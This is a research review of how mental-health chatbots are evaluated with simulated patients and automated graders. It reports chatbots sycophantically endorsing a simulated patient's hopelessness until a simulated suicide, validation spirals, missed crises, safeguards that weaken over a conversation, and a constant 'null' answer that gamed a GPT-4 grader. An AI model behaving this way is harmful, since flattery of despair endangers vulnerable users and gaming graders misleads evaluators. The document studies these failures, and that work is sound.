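Their remedy, PatientAct, makes disclosure depend on trust. A client's trust starts at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4, and each exchange can raise or lower it by up to half a point. The client mentions trouble getting out of bed early on, but hides a childhood rejection until trust is high enough. If the therapist pushes too soon, the client may go quiet, change the subject or argue. Before each reply, the model also chooses an emotional reaction and a behaviour, much as the simulated drinkers do.

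People with a background in psychology rated PatientAct against three older simulators without knowing which was which. PatientAct scored 4.15 out of 5 for behavioural realism, against 3.52 for the best of the others, and 3.82 against 3.15 for the quality of its resistance. When the researchers put the client's whole history into the prompt instead of releasing it gradually, the resistance score fell to 2.78. This matters for the alcohol study, whose patients can choose to avoid vulnerability but have no comparable rule for withholding a secret until the therapist has earned it.

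PatientAct was tested only on depression and anxiety, in single sessions of 15 turns. Sabour and colleagues did not test whether more realistic clients change how a therapist is rated. They did find that a language model is a poor judge of realism. When the reaction and behaviour steps were removed, GPT-5.4 judged the resulting version better and human raters judged it worse on all five qualities.

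Telling a model to play a difficult client doesn't seem to be enough. In *Beyond Compliance*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that prompts produce only superficial resistance because training makes chat models agreeable. They instead trained a client simulator on 1,849 counselling sessions, but a language model had rewritten most of these to add the resistance.

How much a client resists also depends on the therapist. In *When Clients Stop Following* (2026), clients meant to be resistant still cooperated in more than 70% of turns when a general-purpose model was the counsellor. Models specialised for counselling met more argument and denial. The paper concludes that the general-purpose models were avoiding difficult subjects, so a calm transcript isn't necessarily a sign of skill.

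Better profiles can remove many of the obvious errors. Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, created two simulated patients from each of 30 psychiatric cases. One received the raw case notes and an instruction to play the patient. The other used PsyCPG, a system that turns the notes into a life story and a list of facts. PsyCPG marks whether the patient should volunteer each fact, mention it when relevant, reveal it only if asked, or withhold it at first. Two psychology experts interviewed the patients without knowing which version they were interviewing.

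| Interviews with a flagged error, out of 30 | Raw case notes | PsyCPG profile |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 16 | 4 |
| Artificial way of speaking | 12 | 2 |
| Revealed too much | 11 | 3 |
| Unsupported clinical facts | 2 | 1 |

Authenticity ratings rose from 3.47 to 4.50 out of 5. Both kinds of patient ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, a much newer model than the one behind the simulated drinkers, so a newer model alone evidently doesn't solve the problem. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from only two experts using an unvalidated rating form, but the gap is large. Mohammadi and colleagues do not claim that their patients are equivalent to real ones.

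An over-cooperative patient could distort a comparison by improving too easily with a mediocre therapist, or by accepting a harmful therapist's insults too easily and getting worse. The harmful control would then seem to differ more from the other agents than it should. Steenstra and colleagues reply that some findings don't depend on the patient's realism, because a chatbot that endorses a simulated delusion could do the same with a person. This argument is convincing for what the chatbot wrote, but not for the relapses and suicides that the simulation attributes to the patient.

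PatientAct's tests used a therapist told not to push, and the PsyCPG patients were properly interviewed by experts, so neither shows how a good simulated patient should react to contempt. The laboratory experiments on invalidation offer a standard for mild cases. Erikson's invalidated students felt worse, but the difference between the groups soon faded. Researchers could give simulated students the same arithmetic problems and scripted remarks. If the simulated students' mood collapsed, or stayed low for a simulated week, they would be too fragile to use for measuring the effects of a harmful agent.

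## What the simulated comparisons found, and how to read them

All 30 simulated patients who met the harmful control dropped out after a single session. Steenstra and colleagues therefore used only first sessions to compare the harmful control with the other five agents, then compared those five with one another over four planned sessions. The first-session results show that most of the measures can detect open abuse. Over four sessions, plain ChatGPT ranked as the safest agent and a government booklet as the most dangerous, but that ranking may mostly reflect how long patients stayed.

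### Which measures caught the harmful agent

The table shows how much higher each chatbot scored than the harmful control in the first session. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Measure | Character.AI | Gemini MI | ChatGPT MI | ChatGPT Basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance questionnaire (36 items, patient) | 55.8* | 38.2 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Session rating (4 items, patient) | 13.3* | 11.5* | 9.9* | 11.0* |
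| Share of behaviours that fit motivational interviewing (grader) | 33 points* | 82 points* | 84 points* | 52 points* |
| Empathy and partnership, from 1 to 5 (grader) | 2.67* | 2.70* | 3.04* | 3.10* |
| Drawing out reasons for change, from 1 to 5 (grader) | 1.85* | 1.99* | 2.28* | 2.42* |

All four chatbots scored far higher than the harmful agent on the grader's ratings of fidelity to motivational interviewing and on the share of complex reflections. The harmful agent's reversed instructions made this almost inevitable. But another fidelity measure, the reflection-to-question ratio, was significantly higher than the harmful agent's only for Gemini MI and ChatGPT Basic. That ratio alone therefore could not reliably distinguish ChatGPT with full counselling instructions from an agent that told its patients they would never change.

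The patients' own ratings are a fairer test, since nobody instructed the patients to dislike the harmful agent. The short session rating distinguished the harmful agent from all four chatbots, but the much longer alliance questionnaire distinguished it only from Character.AI. The other gaps on the questionnaire were not small. If the score is a plain sum of the 36 items, patients rated ChatGPT MI nearly a point higher per item than the harmful agent. But ratings varied so much between patients that chance could have produced a gap of that size (p = 0.17).

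Character.AI ranked first among the four chatbots on both patient questionnaires and last on all three of the grader's measures in the table. One clinician who saw the results found this familiar, because early in their career clients had liked the sessions but done badly.

The paper reports coefficients for adverse outcomes on a logarithmic scale, so raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient converts it into a ratio. ChatGPT Basic's coefficient was −0.32, which gives a ratio of 0.73, meaning its patients had about 27% fewer adverse outcomes in the week after the first session than the harmful agent's patients. The reduction was also 27% for Character.AI, 26% for Gemini MI and 18% for ChatGPT MI, though the ChatGPT MI result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). The booklet had the largest reduction, at 32%.

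These differences are modest for such an extreme contrast. An agent built to shame people caused only about 1.4 times as many simulated bad outcomes as ordinary ChatGPT. Part of the excess is dropout, which the study counts as a bad outcome. All of the harmful agent's patients dropped out.

### Why the harmful agent's patients had fewer crises

The harmful agent did best on one measure, imminent self-harm. The grader recorded one such event in the harmful agent's first sessions, compared with 12 for Character.AI, 14 for ChatGPT MI, 16 each for Gemini MI and the booklet, and 23 for ChatGPT Basic. The paper reports these results as coefficients and p-values, and these counts are the only whole numbers that fit both. The grader examines each message separately, so one patient can account for several events.

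Steenstra and colleagues call the finding paradoxical and suggest that the harmful agent's patients probably dropped out before they could express such distress. Dropout can't explain a difference in the first session, because the simulation decides who drops out during the following week. But patients could also end a session early, and those who met the harmful agent had good reason to. A shorter conversation gives a patient fewer chances to mention self-harm. Counting crises per hundred patient messages would show how much of the difference session length explains.

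The patients may also have kept such thoughts to themselves. People don't readily confide in someone who is insulting them, and a realistic simulated patient shouldn't either. In that case the count partly measures willingness to disclose, and ChatGPT Basic's 23 events could mean that its patients felt able to talk. The total alone can't show whether an agent caused the crises or only heard about them, which would be fairly good news.

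The agents' responses to a crisis are easier to judge. Judging by the first-session coefficients, Character.AI never recommended emergency services or flagged a human supervisor, despite its 12 self-harm events. Over the whole course, the two agents with crisis instructions asked about danger significantly more often than Character.AI, as they were instructed to, and ChatGPT MI did so more often than ChatGPT Basic. The instructions made no detectable difference to how often ChatGPT tried to reduce the danger once a crisis had begun.

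### A ranking that follows how long patients stayed

Steenstra and colleagues added up each patient's adverse outcomes across all sessions, excluding the harmful control. ChatGPT Basic had 217, Gemini MI 262, Character.AI 268, ChatGPT MI 362 and the booklet 489. They call this ranking a "safety hierarchy".

A patient who stays for the full course has four simulated weeks in which things can go wrong, compared with one for a patient who leaves after one session. The paper describes sums over sessions and mentions no adjustment for this difference. A standard test on the raw totals, ignoring sessions, gives p = 0.021 for ChatGPT Basic against Character.AI and p = 0.794 for Gemini MI against Character.AI. Both match the published values to the third decimal, which confirms that no adjustment was made.

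The omission matters because the agents lost patients at very different rates. The paper reports dropout after the first session only as coefficients, but readers can convert these to patient counts because all 30 of the harmful agent's patients left. ChatGPT MI's coefficient was −1.32, which means it lost about 8 patients (30 × e^−1.32, or 30 × 0.267).

| Agent | Patients lost after session 1, out of 30 | Adverse outcomes in week 1, compared with the harmful control | Adverse outcomes over the whole course |
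|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Basic | 17 | 27% fewer | 217 |
| Character.AI | 13 | 27% fewer | 268 |
| Gemini MI | 12 | 26% fewer | 262 |
| ChatGPT MI | 8 | 18% fewer | 362 |
| Booklet | 2 | 32% fewer | 489 |

Agents that kept more patients accumulated more adverse outcomes. The only exception was the trivial difference between Character.AI and Gemini MI. The booklet had the fewest adverse outcomes in the first week, when every agent had 30 patients, but the most over the whole course, with 2.25 times as many as ChatGPT Basic.

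The harmful control shows how misleading the totals can be. The first-week coefficients and their p-values imply that its patients had roughly 190 to 205 adverse outcomes in total, fewer than ChatGPT Basic's 217. If the researchers had included it in the four-session ranking, it would have ranked as the safest of the six agents, because it drove all its patients away before many adverse outcomes could be recorded.

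It is unclear how much of the ranking would remain after a correction. The harmful agent held 30 of the study's 369 sessions. The other five agents held the remaining 339, with a total of 1,598 adverse outcomes, or 4.7 per session. If each of these five had exactly that rate, the published totals would require about 46 sessions for ChatGPT Basic, 56 for Gemini MI, 57 for Character.AI, 77 for ChatGPT MI and 104 for the booklet. Each of those numbers is possible, given how many patients left after the first session. The totals are therefore compatible with five equally safe agents, but also with real differences between them. Knowing how many sessions each agent held would help greatly in determining which is true.

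An invented example shows how a safer agent can look worse. Two chatbots each start with 20 patients. Some patients leave after the first week, and the rest stay for all four weeks.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who leave after week 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Weeks observed | 20 + (8 × 3) = 44 | 20 + (18 × 3) = 74 |
| Adverse outcomes per patient per week | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Total adverse outcomes | 88 | 111 |

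Chatbot B's patients have a quarter fewer bad outcomes in any given week, but 26% more in total, only because they keep using it for longer.

The obvious correction is to compare rates per week. Statistical models of counts can do this with one extra term, called an offset, and the researchers have published their source code, so the change would be simple. Rates would still be biased if the patients who were doing worst left first, because those who remained would look healthy whatever the agent did. Rates also omit the weeks after someone leaves, when a person whom a chatbot has humiliated may do very badly.

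Following real people after they leave a trial is expensive, but simulating what happens to them costs almost nothing. The researchers could generate all four weeks for all 180 pairings, including the patients who had stopped treatment, and count everything that happened. Any harm that followed would then count against an agent that drove patients away, while an agent whose patients left because they felt better would not be penalized.

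The paper reports that dropout over the whole course did not differ significantly between the five agents, but that comparison does not distinguish people who left in week 1 from those who left in week 4. The difference between 17 and 2 dropouts after the first session is far too large to be due to chance. Steenstra and colleagues also warn against treating every dropout as a failure, because people with milder drinking problems often attend only one or two sessions of motivational interviewing regardless of its quality.

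The significance tests also wrongly treat each adverse outcome as an independent event. A language model picks all of a patient's outcomes for the week together, and many of the patients are repeat runs of the same persona. The p-values for the totals are therefore probably too small, even before accounting for exposure.

### Did the therapy instructions do harm?

ChatGPT MI, which was given instructions in motivational interviewing, had 67% more adverse outcomes than ChatGPT Basic. The researchers had expected the instructions to make it safer. They argue that a model told to play a therapist focuses on asking open questions and reflecting feelings, and becomes less cautious than it was trained to be. They conclude that instructions alone can't be relied on for clinical safety.

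Retention is a simpler explanation for much of the gap. After the first session, 22 of ChatGPT MI's patients remained in treatment, compared with at most 13 of ChatGPT Basic's. In the first week, when the two had equal numbers of patients, ChatGPT MI had only about 13% more adverse outcomes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The instructions may still have done some harm, but this comparison provides little evidence of it. If the instructions are why more patients came back, the gap could even reflect a benefit.

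The comparison between ChatGPT MI and Gemini MI has the same problem to a lesser degree. The two agents had identical instructions, and Gemini MI had 100 fewer adverse outcomes, so the researchers conclude that the choice of model was critical. But Gemini MI also lost 12 patients after the first session, compared with 8 for ChatGPT MI.

Progress scores support the researchers' interpretation better. On the recovery questionnaire that patients completed before each session, scores rose significantly over the course with ChatGPT Basic and Gemini MI, did not change detectably with ChatGPT MI and Character.AI, and fell with the booklet. Patients improved significantly faster with ChatGPT Basic (p = 0.019) and Gemini MI (p = 0.036) than with ChatGPT MI. Unlike sums, these scores do not automatically get worse when a patient stays longer.

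Selection can still distort these trends. A patient who left after the first session completed the questionnaire only once and can't show any change. The trend for ChatGPT Basic therefore comes from no more than 13 of its 30 patients, who may well have been the ones it suited. The booklet's trend comes from 28 patients, including people who might have quit a chatbot. Patients have little reason to stop using a booklet, so those who were getting worse stayed in the data.

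The suicide counts show the opposite pattern from the totals. There were four suicides each with Character.AI and the booklet, three with ChatGPT Basic, and one each with the two agents that had therapy and crisis instructions. ChatGPT MI had fewer than ChatGPT Basic even though its patients stayed longer. None of these differences was statistically significant, and the counts are so small that a few different random choices by the model could reverse the order. Steenstra and colleagues still consider them a reason for concern about ChatGPT Basic, which is hard to reconcile with their calling it the safest model overall.

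This study is therefore not enough reason to remove counselling instructions from a chatbot. However, clinicians who saw the results suggested a plausible way such instructions could backfire. One observed that most clients don't want motivational interviewing all the time, and another wondered whether doing it perfectly might cause more harm. A chatbot that answers every statement with only a reflection could frustrate people much as generic replies do. Testing this would require comparing agents that follow the method to different degrees and tracking every patient for the same period.

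### What went wrong in the Character.AI transcripts

The grader also counted severe mental breakdowns, in which a patient loses touch with reality. There were 13 with Character.AI, 12 with ChatGPT MI, 7 with ChatGPT Basic, 4 with the booklet and 2 with Gemini MI. Character.AI and Gemini MI lost nearly the same number of patients after the first session, so exposure is unlikely to explain the contrast between them. The instructions don't explain the difference between ChatGPT MI and Gemini MI, because both agents had the same ones.

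The researchers read the flagged transcripts and identified co-rumination as the main cause. They describe three stages in the Character.AI sessions.

1. Arguing inside the metaphor. A patient compared depression to being trapped underground. The chatbot responded with practical suggestions for getting out, as though the place were real. The patient answered each suggestion with a reason that it would fail, and ended by denying that they still had a body or a self.
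2. Accepting the premise. The patient described their own mind as a machine that produces pain. The chatbot praised the image and developed it, which left the patient with no way of thinking about their mind that did not involve suffering.
3. Confirming worthlessness. The patient recalled a father's contempt. The chatbot restated the father's view at length and then added a bleak prediction of its own about the patient's future.

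The simulated patient died by suicide in the week that followed.

Each of these replies takes up the patient's exact words and adds to them, as a complex reflection does, so none of them is generic. This explains why Character.AI did well on that measure. Its share of complex reflections in first sessions was 87 percentage points above the harmful agent's, so at least 87% of its reflections in those sessions were complex. The replies endorse what the user said, and a scale based on attention to the user's words will score them highly too. The grader rated Character.AI lower than the other three chatbots for drawing out reasons for change, so at least one measure differed in the right direction.

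Steenstra and colleagues call the pattern "AI Psychosis" and attribute it to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users that models acquire from being trained to be helpful. They say that the chatbot directly contributed to the simulated patient's suicide. The transcripts show the chatbot agreeing with things that no competent therapist would accept. The causal claim is weaker because the patient was also a language model and tended to use elaborate metaphors, whereas a real drinker might have objected when the chatbot kept talking about mines.

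Tests without a simulated patient have found related behaviour. The Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) describes companion chatbots that at first discouraged users from abruptly stopping their medication, but whose safeguards weakened as the conversation went on. The simulated breakdowns also came late. The coefficients imply that only three of Character.AI's 13 occurred in first sessions, when it had the most patients. A test of one message and one reply would miss a fault that develops this way.

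### How small a fault could the measures detect?

The main evidence that the study's measures work is that they identified the harmful agent. But measures that detect such a large difference may still miss smaller ones, so this result doesn't establish the framework's validity for "fine-grained comparisons" between the other agents, although Steenstra and colleagues say it does.

On the alliance questionnaire, a gap had to be somewhere around 40 points to reach significance. Gemini MI's 38-point gap from the harmful agent narrowly missed, while Character.AI's 56-point gap passed easily. Suppose an agent is friendly and competent but occasionally tells patients they are overreacting, and this lowers its score by 10 points. To detect a gap that small, a quarter of the threshold, the researchers would need about 16 times as many runs, because random error shrinks only with the square root of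 the number of runs.

The researchers argue that 30 pairings were enough. They repeatedly resampled their results and estimated that the uncertainty in each measure had nearly stopped shrinking after 10 pairings on average and 23 at most. But random error keeps shrinking as runs are added, and four times as many would still halve it. Resampling the same 15 personas also can't show how other personas would react.

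*A Risk Ontology for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Virtual Agents* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, criticises existing evaluations for being insensitive to subtle changes in patients. The harmful control was not subtle, so it can't show whether the new framework detects such changes any better.

Graded harmful controls would test a measure directly. The simplest design compares four versions of one ordinary chatbot that are identical except for the share of replies replaced with prewritten dismissive ones, which is none, one in twenty, one in ten or one in five. If the measure works, scores should worsen steadily as that share rises. The smallest share that reliably changes the scores is the measure's limit of detection. A finding of "no difference" between two products would then mean that they differ by less than that amount.

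A second series could vary the kind of fault. Each of these agents would behave well apart from a single flaw.

| Agent | Its only fault | Measure that should change | Measure that might miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | Offers everyone the same few sympathetic sentences | Share of complex reflections | Session rating, if patients find it pleasant |
| Dismissive | Kindly tells patients that they are exaggerating | Alliance, and the rating for empathy | Reflection-to-question ratio |
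| Endorsing | Accepts hopeless predictions along with the feelings | Hopelessness, and the rating for drawing out change | Alliance, and share of complex reflections |

Former clients' accounts suggest other candidates for baseline agents. Steenstra's literature review, *AI Psychotherapy*, describes research in which people who felt harmed by therapy complained that their therapists were rigid, controlling or blaming, or lacked knowledge. Separate agents for these traits would show whether simulated patients react differently to a therapist who blames them than to one who sticks rigidly to a plan.

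If the stock agent scored as well as ChatGPT, the framework could not be used to study generic replies. If one dismissive reply in twenty caused simulated patients to relapse, the patients would be too fragile to trust. Researchers might mistake the second result for impressive sensitivity unless they had decided beforehand how large a reaction was believable.

One disadvantage of graded agents is that somebody has to decide what counts as a small dose of harm. A dismissive reply to a complaint about work does not do the same harm as the same reply to a confession of relapse. The researchers could control for this by inserting the replies at comparable points, such as right after a patient first mentions shame. Clinicians who did not know the study's purpose could also rate the inserted replies, which would provide an independent scale for the doses.

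### Why people who saw the results wanted a human baseline

The researchers used an interactive dashboard to show their results to nine people: three mental-health professionals, two AI developers, two people who test AI systems by trying to make them fail, and two policy experts. They mostly found the dashboard useful, and most often asked for it to include a comparison with human counsellors. One pointed out that the high rates of bad outcomes might be "true of all counselors", because recovery from addiction is hard.

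This objection is serious because the simulated rates are so high. Patients averaged 4.7 adverse outcomes a week, nearly half of the ten kinds the study tracks. Four of the 30 simulated patients who read the booklet, a standard leaflet on cutting down drinking, died by suicide within a simulated month. If anything like that were happening to the leaflet's real readers, somebody would have noticed. The simulation evidently produces severe outcomes too often, at least in some conditions, so its absolute numbers are worthless as predictions. A comparison between agents might still be valid if the excess were the same for all of them, but nobody has shown that it is.

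A human baseline could show how much of the problem comes from the simulated patients. Experienced addiction counsellors could type to the same simulated drinkers under the same length limits. One first session for each of the 30 pairings would be manageable and would avoid unequal exposure. If the counsellors' patients also had nearly five adverse outcomes in the following week, the simulated patients would need fixing before anyone used them to judge a chatbot. If the counsellors' patients did much better, the chatbots' results would look considerably worse.

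Comparing with published results from real therapy is a poorer substitute. Steenstra and colleagues note that the alliance and recovery questionnaires lack standard scores for particular groups, such as people with alcohol problems. Records of harm are also too incomplete for a fair comparison. According to Steenstra, no specific regulations govern how researchers monitor adverse events during psychotherapy trials, and therapists may fail to notice that a client is getting worse or may blame the client for it.

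Scales designed for human therapists offer a partial answer because they use an established standard of competent practice. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes research that scored a chatbot's sessions on such a scale. The chatbot showed remarkable empathy but did not consistently adapt cognitive behavioural techniques to the individual user. The fidelity scores in the alcohol study also have benchmarks for human competence. But these scales measure how well a therapist performs a method, and a client can get worse even when the therapist performs it well.

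Any human comparison should also include newer chatbots. The published simulation covers chatbots as they were in 2025, and their makers have since changed or replaced them. Testing a current model requires little more than connecting it to the simulation and paying for the sessions. Researchers should rerun the old agents alongside it, because any change to the simulated patients would otherwise look like a change in the chatbots.

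## Benchmarks and automated graders: does a bad answer score badly?

Clinicians can't read every conversation a new chatbot might have, so researchers and developers increasingly test chatbots on benchmarks, which combine a set of questions or simulated users with rules for scoring the replies. The scoring is often done by an automated grader, a language model that receives a transcript and a set of written criteria, called a rubric. A grader can score thousands of replies in a day, but if it scores stock phrases as empathy, it will repeat that error throughout the benchmark.

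Researchers usually validate a grader by comparing its scores with clinicians' scores for the same replies. This is necessary but may not be enough, because if nearly all the replies are decent, a grader's scores can match the clinicians' even if it can't detect a bad reply. Including replies known to be bad would test this, much as Steenstra and colleagues used a harmful control to check their measures.

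### How a grader arrives at a score

VERA-MH, an open-source benchmark for how chatbots handle suicide risk, is a typical example. It comes from Spring Health, the company whose prototype chatbot drew complaints about repetition. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure.

1. A language model plays a user, following a description that clinicians wrote. The description sets the user's level of suicide risk and way of talking.
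2. The simulated user has a conversation with the chatbot under test.
3. The grader receives the transcript and the rubric. It picks a rating for each of five things: whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, responded with suitable help, was supportive, and kept safe boundaries.
4. The program runs each of the ten users five times and reports what share of the conversations received each rating.

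Whether a bad answer scores badly depends heavily on the rubric's wording. The table applies two invented rubrics to three of the replies discussed earlier, all to someone who drank again after three weeks, is ashamed, and thinks they will never change. The stock reply is "I'm sorry you're going through this. Your feelings are valid, and I'm here to listen."

| Criterion | Stock | Validating | Endorsing |
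|---|---|---|---|
| **Loose rubric for empathy** | | | |
| Expresses sympathy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids blame | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tells the user that the feelings make sense | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offers to listen or help | Yes | No | No |
| Score | 4 out of 4 | 3 out of 4 | 3 out of 4 |
| **Specific rubric for empathy** | | | |
| Refers to the relapse or the three weeks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Responds to the shame in particular | No | Yes | Yes |
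| Adds an implied meaning, or asks a question that fits this user | No | Yes | No |
| Does not accept that change is hopeless | Yes | Yes | No |
| Score | 1 out of 4 | 4 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |

The stock reply scores highest under the loose rubric because it contains every ingredient on the list. It scores lowest under the specific rubric, which is an improvement. The problem is that it now scores below the endorsing reply, which tells a despairing person that trying again is probably pointless. When points are added up, those earned for attentiveness can offset a dangerous statement. VERA-MH avoids this by basing the rating in each area on the worst fault.

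### A constant answer that beat real models

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested about the simplest kind of bad answer on three general-purpose benchmarks. They built "null models", programs that give the same answer to every question. One of the benchmarks has 805 questions, and for each one a GPT-4 grader picks the better of two answers, one from the null model and one from a real model.

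Constant answers that only praised themselves won less than 1% of these comparisons. But a constant answer whose formatting confused the grader about which text to judge won 86.5%, after the benchmark's usual adjustment for length. The best verified real model at the time won 57.5%.

That grader dates from 2023, and the trick depended on how the benchmark presented answers to it, so the figure is weak evidence about current graders. The case is still useful as a general warning, because the grader rejected obviously irrelevant answers yet had a serious weakness that testing more real models would probably not have exposed.

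In mental health, the most worrying constant answer is a sympathetic one. "Your feelings are valid" is never completely irrelevant, so a grader has less reason to reject it than to reject a boast. Any benchmark could include a baseline agent that sends the same few kind sentences to everyone. Suppose this agent averaged 3.8 out of 5 for empathy and a commercial product averaged 4.1. The product's score would look respectable alone, but it would be only 0.3 points higher than the score for stock sympathy.

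### What the mental-health graders have been tested on

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, validated VERA-MH on 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3. Three clinicians rated each conversation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and a GPT-4o grader agreed with their majority verdict at 0.81.

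This was a big improvement on an earlier grader, which had matched clinicians' ratings of how validating and collaborative a chatbot was only 60% of the time, and their ratings of how well it asked about risk 41% of the time. Belli and colleagues found the earlier grader too lenient. *VERA-MH* (2026), a paper from May, attributes the better agreement to narrower questions and a clearer order of steps. Still, all the clinicians in the 2026 validation worked for Spring Health and had trained together on the rubric. The four graders that Bentley and colleagues tried also missed 15% to 23% of clinicians' ratings in the worst category.

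The VERA-MH rubric rates invalidating replies as potentially more harmful than generic ones, which seems sensible. It classes robotic or repetitive replies as "suboptimal" with low potential for harm. Replies that invalidate, blame or shame the user have high potential for harm, and so do replies that validate too much.

But the study can't show that its grader, GPT-4o, detects invalidation. Of the 98 times GPT-4o gave the worst rating, the paper attributes 45 to not asking about suicidal thoughts, 50 to poor guidance towards human help, and 3 to broken boundaries. None was for an unsupportive conversation, so either the three chatbots never invalidated anyone or the grader missed it. A few conversations with a deliberately dismissive agent would have shown whether GPT-4o can detect invalidation.

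The rubric also rates supportiveness only when the user shows signs of suicide risk. A contemptuous reply to someone who is ashamed but in no danger would get no rating. Within these limits, ELIZA could serve as a generic baseline here too, since VERA-MH accepts any program that exchanges text.

SIM-VAIL comes closest to the check that VERA-MH lacks. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes 810 conversations between simulated users and nine chatbots. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as seeking reassurance or permission for something risky. A grader scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions. One dimension covers stigma and invalidation, but none covers generic replies.

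To test the grader, the researchers asked Grok 4 to write pairs of replies to the same messages. For each dimension, one reply was meant to deserve a 1 and the other a 10. They then measured the probability that a randomly chosen bad reply would get a worse score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the median across the 13 dimensions was 0.98.

This shows that the grader can recognise extreme examples. However, Grok 4 wrote the replies from the rubric's descriptions, so a reply meant to be invalidating probably matched those descriptions closely. A kindly "you have nothing to be ashamed of" would be harder to recognise as invalidating. Nobody asked Grok 4 for replies that deserved a 4 or a 5 either, the scores that most stock phrases would presumably get.

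The comparison with clinicians is less reassuring. Twenty-seven doctors rated how concerning the chatbot's replies were in 375 exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the grader's at 0.49 and with one another's at only 0.41. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the grader is at least as reliable as an independent clinician, which is true but doesn't set a high standard. Of the ten doctors who gave a specialty, none was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist on the research team, who scored a third of the full conversations, agreed with the grader much more closely (0.73). The 27 doctors rated only overall concern, so their ratings don't test the grader's invalidation score.

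SIM-VAIL's main finding was that risk was highest when normally supportive behaviour, such as validation, reinforced the user's particular problem. This fits the earlier evidence about endorsing replies. Newer chatbots mostly did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok, but developers have since replaced even the newest models in the study.

A third approach is to train a grader on clinicians' ratings instead of just giving it a rubric. In *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support*, Rahman, Badawi and colleagues (2026) did this with a small open model, TheraJudge. It scores replies from 1 to 5 for guidance, informativeness, relevance, safety, empathy, helpfulness and understanding. Its agreement with clinicians ranged from 0.88 for safety to 0.99 for guidance. The best general-purpose graders reached 0.95 for guidance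 but only 0.73 for relevance and 0.69 for safety. A stock reply ought to lose marks for relevance, so a general-purpose model may be a poor grader of such replies.

TheraJudge's agreement figures probably make it look more accurate than it is. They are based on nine models, so they seem to show mainly that TheraJudge ranks models as clinicians do. Its typical error was 0.82 points on the five-point scale, so it could easily score a mediocre reply as a good one.

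Rahman and colleagues also used TheraJudge to guide a program that rewrites weak replies. They selected 267 replies as low quality, yet a clinician gave these an average of 4.26 out of 5, and only 18% of the ratings were 3 or lower. All of the replies were written by models and intended to help. After rewriting, the average rose to 4.69 in a blind comparison, so TheraJudge's scores evidently help find some real faults. It is still unknown whether TheraJudge would give a low score to a reply that is warm and fluent but empty.

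CounselBench tries to provoke failures differently, using what *TherapyProbe* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) describes as difficult questions written by experts. Although such questions are a good test of a chatbot, testing the grader requires bad answers. *CARE-MH* (2026) scores the replies from CounselBench with the metrics of two other benchmarks, MentalBench and MentalChat16K. Adding a set of stock replies would show which of those metrics can detect them.

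| Grader | Agreement with clinicians | Tried on deliberately bad replies | Tried on deliberately generic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | 0.81, with the majority verdict | No | No |
| SIM-VAIL | 0.49, with individual doctors | Yes, extreme examples | No |
| TheraJudge | 0.88 to 0.99, across nine models | No | No |

The agreement figures come from different statistics and different kinds of rater, so they can't be used to rank the graders. Differences in how the raters were prepared may explain some of the gap between VERA-MH and SIM-VAIL. VERA-MH's clinicians practised with the rubric together, while SIM-VAIL's doctors received an instruction sheet. The clinicians who rated transcripts for *K-Bench*, a benchmark from September 2026, also practised together with a rubric.

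### Measuring how generic a reply is

The most established measure is the share of reflections that are complex. ELIZA scores poorly on it because it mostly repeats what people type. But replies that aren't reflections, such as "I'm here to listen", don't affect the score. A chatbot that offered stock sympathy in 19 replies and one complex reflection in the twentieth would score 100%. Reporting complex reflections per reply would fix this. Neither version would detect endorsing replies like those in the Character.AI transcripts.

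Researchers can also ask directly whether a reply is specific to the user, but a yes-or-no question may be too easy. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) had graders judge whether replies to 146 cognitive behavioural therapy exercises were tailored to the client's situation. All four models scored between 0.96 and 0.99 out of 1, so the measure barely distinguished them.

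A matching test would be harder to pass. A reader would get ten messages from people with similar troubles, along with the chatbot's ten replies in shuffled order, and try to pair them up. If the replies are generic, the reader can only guess and will get about one in ten right. The messages must be similar because otherwise a single word such as "exam" could reveal a match. ELIZA would do well on this test by repeating people's words, so the test should supplement the count of complex reflections.

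Detecting repetition requires comparing replies, either across the turns of one conversation or across users. In a simple example of the second kind, Suhas and colleagues counted the phrase "you are safe" in replies to 250 scenes from trauma therapy. It appeared in 34% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies, 37% of Qwen 3.5's and 42% of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's, but in under 2% of those from a small open OpenAI model. A grader that receives one exchange at a time can't detect this repetition. SIM-VAIL's turn-by-turn scores work that way, so a phrase would score the same on its tenth appearance as on its first. Its scores for whole conversations don't have this limitation.

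### Replies that turn mechanical, and validation that spirals

TherapyProbe looks for faults that develop over many turns. A simulated patient talks to a chatbot, and the patient's distress and trust change with the quality of the replies. At each turn, the patient can make one of six moves, such as expressing more distress, asking for validation or revealing a crisis. A search program explores sequences of these moves and concentrates on the ones that lead to problems, while a second model flags failures.

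Chandra and colleagues ran this search on three small open mental-health chatbots. The chatbots had given suitable crisis resources 85% to 92% of the time when users mentioned suicide directly, but the search still found 67 distinct conversations that went wrong.

| Kind of failure | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Validation spiral: validates hopeless thoughts again and again without offering another view | 19 |
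| Missed crisis: overlooks indirect signs of suicidal thinking | 15 |
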